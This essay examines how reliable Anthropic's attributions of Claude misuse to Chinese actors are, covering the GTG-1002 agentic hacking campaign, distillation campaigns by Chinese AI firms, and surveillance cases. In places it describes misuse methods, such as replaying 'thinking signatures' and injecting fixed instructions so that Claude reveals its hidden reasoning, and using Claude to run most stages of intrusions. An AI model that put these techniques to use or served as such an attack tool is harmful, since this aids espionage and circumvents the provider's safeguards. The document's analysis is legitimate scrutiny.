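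Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wrote that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the output was. Beaumont argued that the techniques were all off the shelf and that existing security products could detect them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that Claude offered speed and scale but questioned whether this was enough to make hackers prefer it to other automation.

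Anthropic's Klein conceded part of this, telling CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and that Claude had to wait for a person to review its survey of a target before testing for ways in. James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute took a similar view in *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star. He thought the campaign showed that hackers could hand over large parts of their work to AI, but that "human orchestration still anchors key elements".

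People who thought the case important had reasons other than the novelty of the techniques. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who testified alongside Graham, acknowledged that the techniques might not be new, but he thought the critical development was that the attackers had used AI to coordinate every stage of an attack. This is consistent with Anthropic's detailed account. The company's claim that the attack happened without "substantial human intervention" is less consistent with that account, because people built the framework, chose the targets and approved the break-ins.

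### Marketing, lobbying and the choice of Claude

Some critics thought Anthropic was promoting itself. Daniel Card, a cybersecurity researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told US senator Chris Murphy that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. He accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

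Anthropic did stand to benefit. It sells AI and ended the report by urging security teams to use AI for defence, and Graham used the case in Congress to argue for export controls on chips. But LeCun's employer, Meta, also had an interest in the argument because it had released open models. The report also embarrassed Anthropic, which had to admit that hackers had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's motives are a good reason to ask for more evidence, but they do not show that the campaign was invented or that the hackers were not Chinese.

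The security researcher known as the Grugq questioned why Chinese state hackers had to use Anthropic, an American company, if China was doing so well in AI. Saade thought a state group would do better to build something in-house, because Anthropic was likely to detect it. She suggested that the hackers might have wanted publicity, as a message to Washington. That is hard to reconcile with Graham's account, in which they made an effort to hide their connections. Graham offered a simpler explanation: they chose Claude because American models were the best available. Hackers who expected to avoid detection, or who did not mind losing a few accounts, would have had little reason to settle for a weaker model.

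### Official reactions

China rejected the accusation the day after Anthropic published it. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025) records Lin saying that he was not familiar with the specifics, but that the accusation was groundless and made without evidence, and that China opposes hacking and fights it in accordance with the law. Lin offered no evidence against Anthropic's claim, though The Star's headline described it as "refuted by China". He was largely right that the report itself presented no evidence.

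American politicians mostly accepted the attribution. On 26 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) wrote to Anthropic to request testimony and cited the company's finding that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), also attributed the "high confidence" judgement to Anthropic. CyberScoop's story about the letter was more cautious and called the campaign "likely-Chinese".

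At the hearing on 17 December, several members treated the attribution as established. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, said that the Chinese government had "just launched the first-ever AI-powered cyber attack against our country". Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman, called it an intentional attack to undermine the United States. Neither statement matches Graham's written testimony, which described the targets as systems belonging to "foreign governments and global companies". Outside Congress, Lee made the same mistake in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, an article for the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, where he wrote that there had been approximately 30 US targets.

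No member asked Graham about the evidence for attributing the campaign to China. All four witnesses came from private companies, so the committee did not hear from a government agency that might have had its own intelligence. When a member asked how much CISA and the Department of Homeland Security could see of such incidents, Graham said he did not know the specifics.

MITRE has added the campaign to its ATT&CK catalogue, attributing it to a "likely China nexus espionage actor". This is a weaker claim than Anthropic's, since "China nexus" means only some connection to China. The entry also follows Anthropic's account closely, so it is not independent confirmation. By December 2026, no government appeared to have published its own finding about GTG-1002, and no victim appeared to have come forward. None of the companies that received the indicators had publicly confirmed the link to China.

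### What Anthropic wrote a year later

In a written answer to a congressman after the December hearing, Graham still called the operation "CCP-backed". In its September 2026 report, Anthropic called it a "suspected state-sponsored campaign" and did not mention China in that passage. Anthropic did not explain the new wording. It also described other groups in the report as "suspected", so it may have adopted a more cautious style. Even so, "suspected" fits the published evidence better.

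Anthropic also reported that the approach it had seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of actor it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Publicly available programs such as PentAGI now provide much of what the GTG-1002 hackers had to build themselves, so the company no longer regards sophistication as a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

The scale of the GTG-1002 campaign was poor evidence that a state was behind it, because one person with an AI model may be able to do the work of ten. Treating skill as a sign of state backing had relied on the assumption that a large operation needed a large team, which few organisations other than governments would pay for. Klein estimated that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, and Anthropic warned in the report that groups with less experience and fewer resources could now potentially run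 similar attacks.

Skill was probably a somewhat better clue in September 2025 than a year later, since Klein described the framework as difficult to build. But The Stack noted at the time that off-the-shelf tools for automating this kind of work were already easy to find.

Most of the reasons that Klein and Graham gave still hold despite this change, because overlapping infrastructure or a choice of targets can point to a particular group however skilled its members are. But Anthropic left those reasons out of the November report. Its 13 pages hint at state involvement only by describing the group's apparent resources and professionalism, which is the kind of evidence that Anthropic now considers unreliable.

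## Anthropic's positions on China and export controls, and its 2026 reports

Anthropic lobbies the US government on China policy and also publishes accusations against people in China. In 2025 it accused hackers, and in 2026 it also accused several well-known Chinese AI companies that compete with it. This gave critics more reason to ask whether Anthropic's interests affected its findings.

### Positions on chips and access

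The US government restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones at an apparently low cost, and some commentators concluded that these export controls had failed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in an essay on 29 January that the controls mattered more than ever. NBC DFW reported that he did not regard DeepSeek as an adversary, but that he called export controls "one of our most powerful tools" for keeping America's position in AI. In February he discussed technical defences against the copying of AI models with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology.

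In March 2025 Anthropic urged the White House to tighten the chip controls. In April it supported the "diffusion rule", a Biden-era regulation that would have limited chip exports to most of the world. It said smugglers had hidden chips in fake pregnancy bumps and among live lobsters. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales". The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May.

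Anthropic also restricted its own sales. Its Supported Regions Policy, which sets out which countries and owners may use Claude, already excluded China. In September 2025 the company extended the ban to firms anywhere that are majority-owned by companies from unsupported regions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives national security as the reason for excluding China and the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Under the extended ban, a majority Chinese-owned business in Singapore would have to hide its ownership to use Claude, even for ordinary office work.

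In January 2026, after the US government decided to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Amodei compared this in Davos to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The regional ban was still in force in September, when Anthropic wrote that it could require identity verification from users whose accounts seemed to operate from China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic did not discuss chip sales in that month's report.

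### The February 2026 distillation disclosure

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for covertly collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a rival.

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. It attributed each campaign with high confidence and published some of its reasons, which it had not done in the November 2025 report on GTG-1002. Data attached to the requests had led investigators to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the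 company's product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders have not seen the underlying data, but this evidence is more specific than language or working hours and much harder to explain away.

Anthropic also used the post to argue for export controls, as Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026) noted. Anthropic wrote that people wrongly took the rapid progress of Chinese labs as evidence that the controls did not work, when that progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It added that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so limiting access to chips also limits distillation.

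This policy argument is weaker than the attribution. A count of exchanges does not show how much a model improved, and 150,000 is a small number to explain DeepSeek's progress. In September Anthropic reported that its own research had found large gains from fewer exchanges than the later campaigns collected, but it gave no figures. Distillation also appeals to labs partly because it saves computing power. If a lab can catch up with fewer chips, a chip shortage holds it back less, so the disclosure could equally support guarding access to models more closely. The evidence that the accounts belonged to the three companies does not depend on Anthropic's view of export controls.

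Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusations in a long-running debate about "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins", and cited Anthropic's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The comparison makes it harder for Anthropic to complain about others taking material without permission, but it has no bearing on who ran the accounts.

### Seven companies in September 2026

In June 2026, before a hearing on AI, Anthropic wrote to the two leaders of the Senate Banking Committee with a further accusation. It said Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to conduct 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. Anthropic called this the largest known attack of its kind on the company, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI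 model capabilities* (2026). In July, the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Anthropic's Fable model to build its new Kimi K3, and threatened sanctions, as Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported.

On 10 September Anthropic published its broadest misuse report so far and attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese companies, again with high confidence.

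| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning and trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers for training |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Secretly passed some customers' requests to Claude and extracted its reasoning |
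| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already captured |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | No figure | No dates | Bought other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors |
| MiniMax | No figure | No dates | Ran a reseller of American models through a shell company, apparently to collect exchanges |

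The companies mainly wanted Claude's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Claude does not normally show this text in full. It returns a "thinking signature", a reference that Anthropic's servers use to look up the full reasoning if the conversation continues. Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the original reasoning. Alibaba instead added a fixed instruction to every request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between text tags before answering.

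Anthropic had good evidence for identifying the companies because some of them used Claude to build the systems that copied it. SenseTime used it to write the distillation pipeline, and Alibaba used it to work on internal infrastructure for developing models. Such code and instructions can reveal an employer far more reliably than an IP address. But Anthropic published only a few sample prompts, without the records that tie them to each company.

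Anthropic's totals are less certain than its identification of the companies. Its figure for Alibaba grew fivefold between June and September, although the two periods overlap, and Anthropic did not explain the difference. The traffic may have grown, since it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or investigators may have found more accounts. The companies also shared resellers, and some accounts in one of Alibaba's pools carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so investigators could not assume that every request from an account came from one company. The counts for Moonshot and DeepSeek may also include ordinary customer requests that neither company used for training.

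The report does not support the White House's specific claim about Kimi K3. Anthropic wrote that the vast majority of the customer requests it caught Moonshot relaying in one ten-day period went to its Opus models. Its account of Moonshot did not mention Fable. The only attempt to distill Fable that it described was by Zhipu, which gave up. The White House may have had other information.

All of these are attributions to companies. Anthropic did not claim that the Chinese government had ordered or paid for the distillation.

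### Replies from Beijing

Chinese officials have replied more fully than the companies. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state-run Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a story about the June letter. The "Chinese expert" in the headline was Tian Feng, who attributed the accusation to "technological hegemony anxiety". Tian is a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused less than three months later.

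CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, notes that in July China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries. The ministry repeated much of this argument on 9 September, after US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation. It called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the same day that she had not read the specific reports, and credited China's progress to self-reliance (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026)). Both spoke a day before Anthropic published its report,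 so neither was responding to its evidence.

The Commerce Ministry mostly defended distillation as a technique, which Anthropic also considers legitimate. Anthropic objects to fake identities, stolen payment cards and copying without permission. The ministry said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, but it also said that China's open-source models were available to companies everywhere. Using an openly released model is quite different from using stolen credentials to reach one that its developer has closed to you.

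The US agencies' accusation is valuable corroboration if they gathered their own evidence, but it adds little if they relied on data from Anthropic and other American AI companies.

China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cites people with knowledge of the matter. Anthropic said the requests it received included login details for a Russian government database and surveillance footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The investigation does not mean the regulator believes Anthropic's claim, but it may provide a better test of it, because the regulator can demand the companies' records and Anthropic's other critics cannot.

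### How the report words its other China cases

Anthropic's wording varies much more in the cases of surveillance, hacking and weapons research. In GTG-14010, an operator used Claude to analyse messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, then to recruit people in Syria who could inform on Uyghur military units there. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude translated the replies and checked whether the deception sounded convincing. Anthropic said it had low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security "rather than a state security organ acting directly". The low rating applies to the choice between a contractor and an agency. Anthropic called the operation "government-aligned" without giving a confidence level.

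Anthropic reached that broader judgement because the operator worked in Chinese, drafted bids for government surveillance contracts and looked for targets with relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Anthropic argued that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage. Carrying out a threat probably would require such ties, but a freelancer could bluff or collect the names in the hope of selling them.

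GTG-14022 produced daily briefings on dissidents and foreign news coverage. Some of the briefings recommended action that only a state could take. Anthropic had medium confidence that GTG-14022 was a contractor with government clients, and high confidence that two groups of accounts belonged to the same actor. Because the ratings are separate, readers can accept the link between the accounts and still doubt the link to the government.

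Anthropic gave no rating in GTG-14021, although it had some of its best evidence of state involvement there. It connected one user to a municipal cyber police unit that had Claude Code query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. Few people outside the government would have access to that database. A second user, whom Anthropic described in one place as a police academy student and in another as a police academic, had Claude name ten private citizens as targets for "control". Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* reported that "the Chinese government" had used Claude to pick such targets, but Anthropic's summary of this trend had referred only to "actors in the PRC".

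The hackers in GTG-10007 were Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. The group targeted about 50 organisations, surveyed government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products. Anthropic called this an espionage operation and said that some of the collected material fitted "state intelligence priorities", but did not call the group state-sponsored.

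That restraint was sensible, because the group's choice of victims does not clearly suggest a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic wrote that the hackers concentrated their hands-on efforts "exclusively on domestic China victims", but it also said in the same case that they had retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. An automated workflow may have done that without a person at the keyboard, but Anthropic did not say so. Students who break into Chinese companies could be criminals, trainees or aspiring contractors, and some may later work for the state.

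Anthropic was less careful in GTG-17003, where a self-described defence intelligence writer used Claude to research American microwave weapons. Anthropic inferred "state-grade tradecraft" from the "breadth and sophistication" of the work. It no longer trusts that kind of evidence in hacking cases, and Claude can make an amateur's research look professional too.

Anthropic named no countries in its five biology cases, which included work on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, intended for a military research institute. The company explained that the users were working scientists, that it did not claim they meant harm, and that identifying them or their laboratories could endanger them. This is a good reason to withhold names and institutions, but a weaker one to withhold the name of a large country. Still, the country and the research topic together might be enough to identify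 a small laboratory.

Readers could still guess the countries, because Anthropic wrote that the users were in regions it does not serve and referred to "state actors of concern". Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, listed the virus research among the things AI models were helping "U.S. adversaries" do. Anthropic's phrasing encouraged this reading, although it had not named any adversary in those cases.

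### Whether Anthropic's interests affect its attributions

Anthropic has reasons to make Chinese companies look bad. It competes with them for customers, and some businesses may avoid a cheaper Chinese model if they think it will leak their data. It wants tighter export controls and sent the Alibaba accusation to senators just before a hearing. It also holds nearly all the evidence and decides which cases to publish.

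Some evidence suggests that these interests did not strongly affect Anthropic's attributions. The November 2025 report never mentioned export controls, although Graham used the case to argue for them in Congress a month later. In the September 2026 report, Anthropic was more confident about some other governments than about China's. It had high confidence in linking a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates and two surveillance units to Iranian security agencies, while its explicit ratings for Chinese state contractors were low and medium. These differences seem to reflect the evidence. The instruction file in the Emirati case named senior officials as the work's intended recipients, and users in a separate group of Iranian propaganda cases repeatedly told Claude which institutions they worked for.

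Naming Russia and Iran is only slight evidence of impartiality, because both are American adversaries and accusing them carries little political risk for Anthropic in Washington. The Emirati case is more informative, since the UAE is an American partner. The case of a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites is also more informative, as Anthropic said it had found no evidence that any government directed the operation. Anthropic also concluded that a Russian team building attack drones was a group of freelancers, not a state body, even though the team claimed to have received money from Russia's defence ministry.

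This comparison cannot rule out selection bias. Anthropic could describe every published case fairly and still give a distorted picture by publishing more of the Chinese ones.

Anthropic would have a commercial motive to accuse Alibaba whether or not Alibaba had copied Claude, so that motive is weak evidence either way. The motive also gives Anthropic a reason to look for distillation, and it will find more real cases if it looks harder. Its interests matter most in the judgments where it has the most discretion, such as whether a user worked for a government or how much distillation contributed to China's progress.

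Anthropic's critics have motives too. Beijing wants to protect its AI industry, and Nvidia wants to sell chips. Dismissing claims because of motive would mean dismissing those of every party to the dispute. A good reputation, or an accuser's willingness to embarrass itself, also can't make up for missing records. For the distillation claims, those records would include account data that an independent auditor could examine, or the accused companies' logs.
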